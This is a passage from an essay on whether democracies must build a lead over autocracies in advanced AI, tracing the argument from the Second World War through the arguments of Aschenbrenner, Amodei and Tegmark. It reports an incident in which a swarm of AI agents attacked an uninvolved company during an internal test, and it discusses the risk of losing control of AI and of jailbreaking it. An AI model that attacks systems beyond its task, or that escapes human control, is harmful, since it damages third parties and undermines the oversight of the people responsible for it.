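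But Harrison did not include democracy in these regressions. The richest countries in his data, among them the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, were all democracies, so any advantage from democracy would show up as an advantage from wealth. If free institutions make countries rich, controlling for wealth hides their contribution. Samples of fourteen to twenty countries are also too small to separate the two effects. Harrison warns against generalising far beyond 1914 to 1945, because earlier economies could not devote half their output to war, and since then nuclear weapons have let quite small or poor states acquire enormous destructive power.

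### Did liberal institutions make the United States so powerful?

An obvious objection to Gat is that American size was no accident, because free institutions attracted tens of millions of immigrants and rewarded those who built railways and steel mills. Gat accepts much of this, writing that a liberal regime had a lot to do with American economic success and, because it appealed to immigrants, even with the country's size. But he points out that Canada, Australia and New Zealand had the same British political heritage and never became great powers. In 1938 these three and South Africa together had only 30 million people.

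This comparison shows that liberal institutions were not enough, but it does not show that they were unimportant. Brazil is larger than the United States without Alaska and also attracted many immigrants, yet it stayed far poorer. Total output is population multiplied by output per head. If land and location explain most of the population, and institutions explain much of the output per head, it makes no sense to ask which of them won the war. The United States also took some of its land by conquest, through the war with Mexico and the removal of Native Americans, and this can hardly be credited to liberalism.

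The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry make a different objection in *The myth of the autocratic revival* (2009), arguing that closed government caused the blunders that doomed the Axis. Nobody in Hitler's system could stop him from invading the Soviet Union and then declaring war on the United States. The Japanese army and navy kept their plans from each other and ran separate, incompatible production systems. The Americans and British quarrelled constantly but coordinated far better than the Axis powers.

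Their best example is Hitler's declaration of war on the United States, four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. American size could decide the war in Europe only if the United States fought there, and the declaration ensured that it would. Roosevelt might well have brought the country in anyway, but a dictator's poor judgement contributed to what Gat treats as external luck.

Their other examples are weaker. Stalin's system was at least as closed as Hitler's, and he ignored repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941, but he ended the war on the winning side. The Soviet Union also belonged to the alliance that pooled its resources so well. On wasteful production, Deudney and Ikenberry say that Hitler delayed full mobilisation because he feared popular discontent, and Gat too describes German production in 1940–42 as lax. But Harrison had already reported newer research which found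 that Germany squeezed its civilians quite hard from early on, and that most of the slack was in the arms industry. Democracies wasted resources too. In March 1942, American officers warned that the country would end up with tanks without guns and guns without sights. The United States could absorb such mistakes better than Germany because it was larger.

### The years of American dominance, and China

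Robert Kagan's argument in Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* supports Gat's claim about the biased sample. Kagan, a writer on American foreign policy, argues that the spread of democracy has followed the balance of power. After 1945 the United States imposed democracy on West Germany, Japan and other countries it occupied. Between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, the number of democracies rose to about 120. Kagan cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who judged American support "critical" to democratisation in ten countries, including the Philippines and Peru, and a contributing factor in six more, including South Korea and Taiwan. The liberal revolutions of 1848 failed partly because Prussian and Russian troops crushed them while Britain and France stayed neutral.

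South Korea and Taiwan are standard examples of countries that grew rich and then became free. If American influence helped them do so, they are weaker evidence of what happens when a rich autocracy doesn't need American protection.

But American dominance alone cannot explain the pattern. From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, when the United States was at least as dominant as it was later, democracy collapsed in Brazil, Chile, Greece, Indonesia and many other countries. The United States was complicit in some of these reversals, including the coup in Chile. Kagan answers that American policy changed in the mid-1970s, as Congress began to cut aid to dictators. That is plausible, but it means that outside influence depended on American choices as well as American power. Local demand for democracy mattered too. Kagan accepts that Ronald Reagan would have preferred to keep supporting Ferdinand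 Marcos in the Philippines, and that the crowds in Manila forced him to stop.

China is the only real test of Gat's thesis because no other country is autocratic, capitalist and too large to depend on the United States. Russia is much smaller and relies largely on its natural resources, and Singapore, the one rich and semi-authoritarian economy Gat could point to in 2007, is a city. As Plattner observes, the case for an authoritarian resurgence would look weak without China. Germany in 1938 had about half as many people as the United States, while China has about four times as many. If Germany and Japan lost because they were too small, and the Soviet Union lost because its economy was planned, China has neither weakness.

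Even so, Gat did not predict that China would win. He noted forecasts that its economy would overtake America's in the 2020s, but added that its wealth per head would still be only a little over a third of America's and would take several more decades to catch up. China's economy has been larger by purchasing power for about a decade, but is still well behind at market exchange rates. Gat also accepted that China might yet democratise, and called the United States and its alliance with Europe the most important hope for liberal democracy.

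China also differs from the earlier capitalist autocracies in how it can justify unequal rule. Imperial Germany and imperial Japan could appeal to monarchy and tradition. Plattner argues that the Chinese Communist Party has only Marxism-Leninism, which, in Gat's own words, "is no longer believed by anybody". Without elections or a credible doctrine, a government may have to rely on growth and force. That could be a serious weakness in a long economic slump, but the party has stayed in power for more than fifteen years since Plattner wrote.

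If size is what matters, the American allies that Kroenig stresses should count too. On Gat's reasoning, that coalition would be a better reason for confidence than democracy itself, but only while it holds together.

### Why the United States built the bomb and Germany did not

A race for advanced AI would be more like past technological contests than like tank production. Germany had a head start in nuclear physics. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms, and within a year the German army was funding research into military uses of fission. But the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, while German physicists never even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

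Regime type explains the movement of scientists better than it explains any other part of this outcome. From April 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish professors from German universities. Hans Bethe was among those who left, and he later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Enrico Fermi left fascist Italy, where new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, and in 1942 he built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. Two exiles in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was much too low, but it convinced British officials that a bomb was feasible. Chance also played a part, because Britain largely kept the two men out of its secret radar research, which left them free to think about fission.

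Yet the exodus of scientists from Germany followed from Nazi racism more than from autocracy itself. Imperial Germany was only half democratic, and it led the world in physics and chemistry with the help of many Jewish scientists. Albert Einstein moved to Berlin in 1914, under the Kaiser. An autocrat can drive out a country's best researchers more easily than a democratic leader can, because no court or parliament will stop him, but most autocrats don't want to.

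Industrial scale mattered at least as much as talent. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost about two billion dollars, well under one percent of US spending on the war. It employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Britain was also a democracy and had roughly comparable talent, including exiled scientists, and for a while it was ahead in the theory. But it was a smaller country that could not spare the factories in wartime, and in 1943 it merged its work into the American project.

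The Germans also made choices that look worse in hindsight than they did then. The physicist Walther Bothe tested how graphite behaves in a reactor and, probably because his sample was impure, concluded that it would not work. The Germans turned instead to heavy water, which came mainly from a single Norwegian plant that saboteurs could attack. In the United States, the Hungarian exile Leo Szilard suspected such impurities and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. In early 1942 the German army decided that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. That judgement was reasonable, since the American bomb came more than two months too late for use against Germany, even though the richest country in the world had worked on it safe from air raids.

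Germany was also able to run a large project at the technological frontier. Harrison counts up to 6,000 German ballistic missiles, no Allied ones, and four Allied atomic weapons. The Nazi government could concentrate resources on a new technology, but it chose one that killed thousands of civilians without changing the course of the war. A general ran the American atomic project in secret, and most members of Congress voted for its funding without knowing what it was for. The project drew on scientists whom an open society had attracted, but a dictatorship could have copied its methods.

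### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, when the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 the most likely date. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, was able to work at Los Alamos because of the same openness to foreign scientists that had brought the United States many brilliant physicists. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design, and other spies confirmed parts of it.

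The stolen design saved time, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and trained engineers. The historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so theft saved roughly two to three years. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951, which supports this estimate. The project otherwise depended on capable physicists, prison labour, ore from occupied Eastern Europe, and a government that gave it priority over nearly everything else in a ruined country. Central planning is quite good at tasks like this, which have a clear goal, are known to be possible, and don't depend on consumer demand.

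British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of the bomb's design, but a 1946 American law cut Britain off from further help, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. The Soviet Union, a poorer autocracy, thus overtook a democracy that had begun the work earlier. Size and urgency explain this better than regime type does. Being first gave the United States a four-year monopoly, but it did not or could not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

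### Sputnik, and the Soviet lag in computing

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The weight of Soviet hydrogen bombs may explain why it got there first. Soviet engineers needed a very powerful rocket to carry one to the United States, and the same rocket could easily lift a satellite. American bombs were becoming lighter, so American engineers had less need of such a rocket. Many Americans instead took the launch as a sign that the Soviet system produced better science.

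The United States could also have launched the first satellite. In September 1956 an army team under Wernher von Braun, who had built missiles for Hitler, launched a rocket that might have put a small object into orbit if its top stage had carried fuel. But the Eisenhower administration had assigned the satellite project to a separate programme, Vanguard, partly because it wanted the first American satellite to look scientific rather than military. Vanguard's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and von Braun's team succeeded eight weeks later. The Soviet lead of about four months owed something to the concentrated effort that an autocracy can demand, and a good deal to American choices about priorities.

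In computing, the Soviet Union started well and then fell steadily behind. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working computer by 1951, one of the earliest in continental Europe, and his later machines were respectable by world standards. In the late 1960s, officials decided to base the main line of civilian computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The Soviet versions appeared only in the early 1970s, when IBM had already moved on to newer machines. Copying had worked for the bomb because one good design was enough for a long time, but computer designs became outdated every few years, and copying them also meant reproducing a whole industry of components, software and repair.

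Planning explains much of the lag. A Soviet factory manager earned his bonus by meeting an output target, and installing an unfamiliar computer could make him miss it. No start-up could take his customers if he refused. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the economy, but the ministries that would have had to share power and data resisted it, and the leadership declined to fund the full plan in 1970. Hayek's argument about prices was that planners lack knowledge they need, and here they also turned down a tool that might have supplied it. Western restrictions on exports of advanced electronics made catching up harder.

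Political control explains a smaller part. The party kept photocopiers under guard, so it had reason to fear millions of private computers with printers attached. Secrecy also kept military engineers from sharing what they knew with civilian ones. It's hard to say how much difference this made, because a planned economy would have produced few personal computers in any case.

Capitalist autocracies did much better in the same field. South Korea was under authoritarian rule when Samsung entered the memory chip market in 1983. Taiwan's government helped found the chipmaker TSMC in early 1987, a few months before it lifted nearly four decades of martial law. Both countries had access to American technology and customers, which the Soviet Union lacked, so Gat's warning about American influence applies to them too. But both cases show that an autocracy can build an advanced electronics industry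 if it has markets and such access. The Soviet failure in computing is therefore weak evidence about China, which has had markets for decades and has lost only part of its access.

### How much so few cases can show

Suppose one person believes that democracies win three-quarters of great contests against autocracies, and another believes they win half. Three democratic victories in a row would favour the first view by about 3.4 to 1 if they were independent, but the Second World War grew out of the First, and American size was a major factor in all three. If we count them as a single victory for the American side, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

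The technological contests add little to this total. The United States built the first atomic bomb and was far ahead in computing, while the Soviet Union reached orbit first and built a bomb before Britain did. There are more possible causes of these outcomes than there are contests, at least six (regime type, size, wealth, planning, exiles and espionage), so no statistical method could separate them. Comparisons between countries that differ in only one or two respects are more informative. Britain was a democracy like the United States but could not build the bomb during the war, which suggests that scale matters. South Korea and Taiwan had autocratic governments like the Soviet Union's but succeeded in chips, which suggests that planning did the Soviet Union more harm than autocracy did.

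Gat also has too few cases to test his thesis. He can show that American size was necessary for the Allied victory, or close to it, but he cannot show that a larger Nazi Germany would have kept up economically for fifty years, because the war destroyed the regime. He acknowledges this, and claims only that nothing in the record makes a democratic victory inevitable. The record supports this claim well. It contains no completed contest between democracies and a capitalist autocracy of China's size, so anyone who cites 1945 or 1991 as grounds for confidence about AI has to explain why democracies would also defeat an opponent without the weaknesses that decided those contests.

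## The argument that democracies must build a lead on purpose

Even if neither free institutions nor the historical record guarantees that democracies will win, one can argue that they have to try. Most proponents of this argument run AI companies or have advised governments. They think it would be a disaster if an autocracy built the most powerful AI first, that this could well happen, and that democracies can prevent it through chips, security and alliances. Their argument depends on whether democracies can get the lead these writers want and whether they could then use it as intended.

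### Aschenbrenner's case for a two-year lead

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give its owner complete military dominance. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this outcome to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

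He thinks superintelligence could produce the same gap much faster. Billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced. He expects such a lead to overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

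Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months could be decisive, but the Gulf War doesn't support this. At ten years of progress per year, six months would be worth about five years of military technology, which is useful but much less than the coalition's advantage. He therefore needs a separate argument. If AI improves itself quickly enough, one side might have roughly human-level systems while the other already has far better ones, which might disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone has built new weapons. This could happen, but no past war is evidence for it.

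Even for a longer lead, the comparison with the Gulf War is doubtful. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in "Victory Misunderstood" (1996) that technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. He noted that American marines with tanks from the 1960s also suffered very few losses. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training with them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. A superintelligence could design a better missile in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build it. The value of a lead therefore depends on how quickly factories can produce new designs, and Aschenbrenner assumes that robots will make production very fast.

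He rated Chinese models at the time as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he warned against complacency. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI a few years earlier. Chinese chips cost perhaps two to three times as much for the same performance, but making the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of Nvidia's price, so a rich government could absorb the difference. He thought electricity would be the tighter constraint. The largest data centres he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

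China could make up for weaker research by stealing. Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to eventually help the West as much as having a data centre 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he thought an insider could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. Spies could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which would let China run its own copies of an American automated researcher.

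Chinese laboratories have since come close to the frontier, as he feared, though partly by means he didn't discuss. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper whose summary says democracies must lead, attributes their success to talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can distil a rival's model through thousands of fake customer accounts, without breaking into the rival's systems.

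Aschenbrenner prefers a democratic winner for a reason close to Popper's. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can find and correct its errors. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued more confidently to a congressional committee that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI from democracies will be better for everyone. Aschenbrenner's argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require American companies to have good values, but it holds only if the winning country can still correct its errors after winning.

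He also wants a lead for safety, because engineers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. He thinks the United States would rush ahead for fear of China if its lead were only two months, but could use part of a two-year lead for this safety work. Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He considers a treaty before that point fanciful, because either side could break it and win within months.

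After publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on rapid progress in AI, so he has a financial stake in the forecast he urges governments to act on.

### What the entente would do with its lead

Amodei's entente strategy of October 2024 resembles Aschenbrenner's plan but relies more on alliances. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share of the benefits of powerful AI as the carrot, offered to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would be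 better off giving up the competition and accepting the benefits.

This is how Amodei hopes to reach the "eternal 1991", a victory for democracies that lasts. American dominance after the real 1991 did not stop China from growing into a rival within about two decades. To make the next victory permanent, democracies would need either a lead that keeps growing by itself or a bargain that nobody later wants to leave. He does not predict this outcome, and he thinks it will take great sacrifice and commitment.

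Amodei became more specific in January 2025. In The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the new administration to combine faster development with strong export controls. Later that month, after DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier at low cost, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the controls had become more important. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he explains why he thinks parity would not be good enough. If China gets millions of chips, he writes, both countries will have powerful AI, but China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has the larger industrial base. If it can't get them, there will be a "unipolar world", at least for a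 while.

Amodei fears that if a democracy and an autocracy had equally good AI, the autocracy would pull ahead. Kroenig expects the more open of two rivals to pull ahead over time, so someone who accepted his theory would have less reason to worry about a tie.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei opposed selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years. The argument depends on this timing. If powerful AI took until 2045, China would have two decades to build its own chip industry, and the controls would probably have stopped mattering. The essay also calls for strict limits on what democracies do with AI at home.

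The two men would offer China different terms. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave the Communist Party alone. Amodei thinks a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression, and he raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Amodei's terms would do more for people who live under autocracy, but they would give those people's rulers much less reason to agree and more reason to stop the coalition from getting that far ahead.

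### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic added a timeline to this strategy. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two ways the world might look by then, depending mainly on what American policymakers do in 2026.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Closes loopholes in the chip controls and disrupts distillation | Leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls |
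| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Adoption | American industry and science use powerful AI widely | China adopts slightly weaker models and gets more out of them |
| World market | Chinese companies sell only to a small group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies use AI to secure their networks | Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure |

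Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy to bring about scenario one. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. It also wants the government to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and help laboratories share information about them. Finally, it wants the government to promote exports of American AI so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems. There are gaps in the current chip controls and their enforcement. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Such training is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their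 remote use.

In scenario two, the bad one, American models are still a few months ahead in 2028. Their lead today is similar, since Anthropic estimates it at several months or more. China gains in this scenario mostly because it uses AI more widely and sells it more cheaply. But Anthropic calls the intelligence of the models the most important of four "fronts" in the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. If China can shift the balance of power with slightly worse models, adoption may matter more than this ranking implies, and a longer lead at the frontier may protect democracies less.

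Anthropic also leaves out two possibilities. The United States might tighten its controls and find that China keeps up anyway, through better algorithms or its own chips. Or the United States might do little, and China might still fall behind because it lacks money and computing power. Anthropic gives reasons to doubt the first, chiefly that researchers need a lot of computing power to discover better algorithms. But a reader who sees only the two scenarios could easily conclude that the proposed policies are necessary and sufficient.

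All three policies would also help Anthropic's business by weakening its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from copying and opening foreign markets. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) reports that the company has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing.

### Altman, Buchanan and the government

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He described a choice between a democratic future for AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one, and said there was no third option. He too thought the American lead could disappear. He called for better security at laboratories, far more data centres and power stations, clearer rules on exports and investment, and new international bodies to set norms. OpenAI itself needed the data centres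 and power. Six months later, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on such infrastructure.

Ben Buchanan, who wrote *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), was Joe Biden's special adviser on AI. He served in the White House that introduced the chip controls in 2022, so he has a record to defend. In *The New Fire* (2022), he and Andrew Imbrie rejected the idea that AI naturally favours autocracies and argued that the outcome depends on what democracies choose to do.

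Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, calls for fewer rules, faster construction, and exports of American AI to allies. It aims for American dominance rather than the spread of democracy, and in practice the administration has departed from the entente strategy. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026) reports that Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's somewhat older H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for looser rules. Aschenbrenner had warned against building the largest data centres in "dictatorships that offer easy money", yet American companies have since announced large ones in the Gulf monarchies.

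Part of the reason is that China can retaliate. It supplies rare earths for precision-guided missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. In 2025 Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China kept exporting rare earths and the United States reduced tariffs. An American government that tries to extend its lead by every available means may therefore lose supplies it needs. The scenarios for 2028 largely leave out this risk.

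### How the lead came to limit a slowdown

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI companies could not slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). Eight months later he called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He changed his position because he thought the danger had grown, and he didn't claim that the American lead had grown too.

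His plan has three steps. First, each company should let outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democracies should try to reach agreements with autocracies. The lead matters most for the second step. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead they hold, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. So chip controls, originally a way to win, are now also a way to gain time for safety.

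Amodei says that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But most estimates put China less than a year behind, so by his own rule democracies can't yet take the extra time he wants. They would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei expects tighter controls and better security to widen the lead over three to five years. If the danger is 6 to 12 months away, much of that extra lead will come too late.

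An agreement with China could fill the gap, but Amodei thinks a broad one would be very hard to reach because each side would gain so much by cheating. His essay may not have helped. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times described his proposals as containment. Anthropic maintains that China will be more willing to talk when it is well behind, but China could just as well conclude that the talks are a way to keep it behind.

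Another weak point is the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse for safety. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But that test concerns misuse by customers rather than alignment. The swarm that alarmed Amodei came from an American company, and he writes that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

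In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. A slowdown that applied to everyone would reduce the company's growth to some extent, but it could also help preserve its lead.

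### How large a lead is enough?

These writers don't agree on how large the lead must be, because they want it for different purposes. By Aschenbrenner's own comparison, military dominance requires a lead of two or three years. Safety requires as many months as engineers need to make the systems safe, and nobody knows how many that is. For setting the rules of the world market, the price of Chinese models may matter more than how far they lag behind. NDTV quotes Amodei as wanting a lead "as large as possible", which does not specify how large a lead is enough.

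A democracy also can't use the same months of its lead both to make its systems safe and to stay secure against China. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead and pauses for six months to work on safety while China continues. Its lead falls to 18 months, which may still be comfortable. If it starts seven months ahead, the same pause leaves it with one month. If a democracy needs an 18-month lead to be secure against China, it can use only the months beyond those 18 for a pause, and no democracy currently leads by more than 18 months.

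A very large lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or American interests before the advantage became permanent. Aschenbrenner also expects enormous incentives to strike first. He hopes that offering China a deal would prevent this. But the offer would come when the United States was about to become strong enough to destroy China's nuclear forces. China would have to trust it to keep its promise afterwards, which is harder the more decisive the lead is.

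### Can democracies spend a lead on safety?

The calculations above assume that China would continue at the same speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to test this assumption in detail and concludes that it's probably wrong, because Chinese laboratories would lose some of the help they get from following closely. They distil American models, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

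How much this matters depends on what the Americans slow down. If they hold finished models back for another six months of testing, Chinese laboratories also get their material six months later, and the true gap may hardly change. But such a delay protects against misuse more than against loss of control. A later release date would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test.

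If the Americans instead limit the compute they use for research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculates that the top American laboratories' roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds a little over three months, and halving the compute for research would shorten the American lead by about that much. This estimate is rough because the past relationship between compute and progress may not hold once AI does much of the research.

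Parrack (2026) goes further in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the few months' lead in research was never the main American advantage. He puts more weight on a ninefold advantage in total compute. Even if the best models of both countries were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to set several AI defenders against every attacker. This is a good reason to think that a tie would be less terrible than Amodei fears. But the argument only holds while the models are about equally good. Better models could overcome a larger number of copies, as the coalition's better equipment overcame Iraq's larger numbers in the Gulf War.

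Parrack also takes up Aschenbrenner's point about theft. If China can copy a model's weights overnight, the lead hardly exists, and racing to extend it mostly gives China better models to steal. A slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security. It might also lose less time than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

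Many safety measures don't require a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost perhaps 1 to 2 percent, against a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that is about right, governments could require testing and outside evaluators now, and would need a larger lead only for a substantial slowdown.

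It's less clear who would decide to use the lead to slow down. A country's lead doesn't belong to any one company, so if Anthropic stopped for six months by itself, OpenAI would probably overtake it long before any Chinese laboratory did. This is why Amodei wants companies to coordinate, but he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman has said he agrees on the need for pacing. The United States already has a lead, but President Trump doesn't want to use any of it to slow down. KPBS reports that he called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy", and according to Kumari he holds that "whoever wins AI wins".

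The nuclear precedent is not encouraging either. Aschenbrenner says the United States used its lead in nuclear weapons to create a system against their spread, and that no other path has been shown to work. But in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it came only in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. As Aschenbrenner says, the treaty traded civilian technology for restraint, but mainly with countries that had no bomb rather than with America's chief rival.

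The people building the bomb also found it hard to stop once they were ahead. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get there first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the work continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

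## The argument against treating AI as a race between regimes

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want different things from a lead, but both assume that AI is a contest somebody can win. Some of their critics think nobody could win such a contest, and others think an American victory would do much less good than its supporters expect. Neither group predicts that China will build advanced AI first.

### If nobody can control the AI

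In October 2024, the same month Amodei proposed the entente strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked it in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finishing line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety.

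Tegmark is pessimistic about control partly because of how companies train their models. He says most of the work teaches models not to *say* bad things, which is different from not *wanting* bad things. He compares it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also challenges anyone with a real plan for controlling AGI to publish it. A company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI, so he thinks a company that claims to have a secret plan is lying. (It might also just be hoping to win.)

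Tegmark can accept every forecast of an American lead, because he denies that reaching superintelligence first would help. The best reply is that the United States can't end the race by leaving it. If the chance of losing control is moderate and depends on how careful the developer is, the world is safer with a careful developer who has time to spare than with a hurried one. Tegmark's conclusion follows only if the danger is so great that care makes little difference. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face supports him to some extent, since a leading company failed to control systems far weaker than a superintelligence, though the loss of control wasn't permanent.

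At least one promoter of the race has become more worried. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War", is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He said that researchers must leave the "default path", but did not say that America should stop racing.

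Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators approve a jet engine only if it fails less than about once in a million hours. Companies would have to offer a similar numerical guarantee before deploying or even developing AGI. Once the United States and China had each adopted such rules, they would have good reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

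Nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for AGI, so for now this standard would amount to a ban. Tegmark accepts this and thinks AGI is worth waiting decades for. But a government will ban AGI out of self-interest only if it shares his view of the danger. One that expects its own laboratories to keep control of AGI would see the ban as giving up an advantage.

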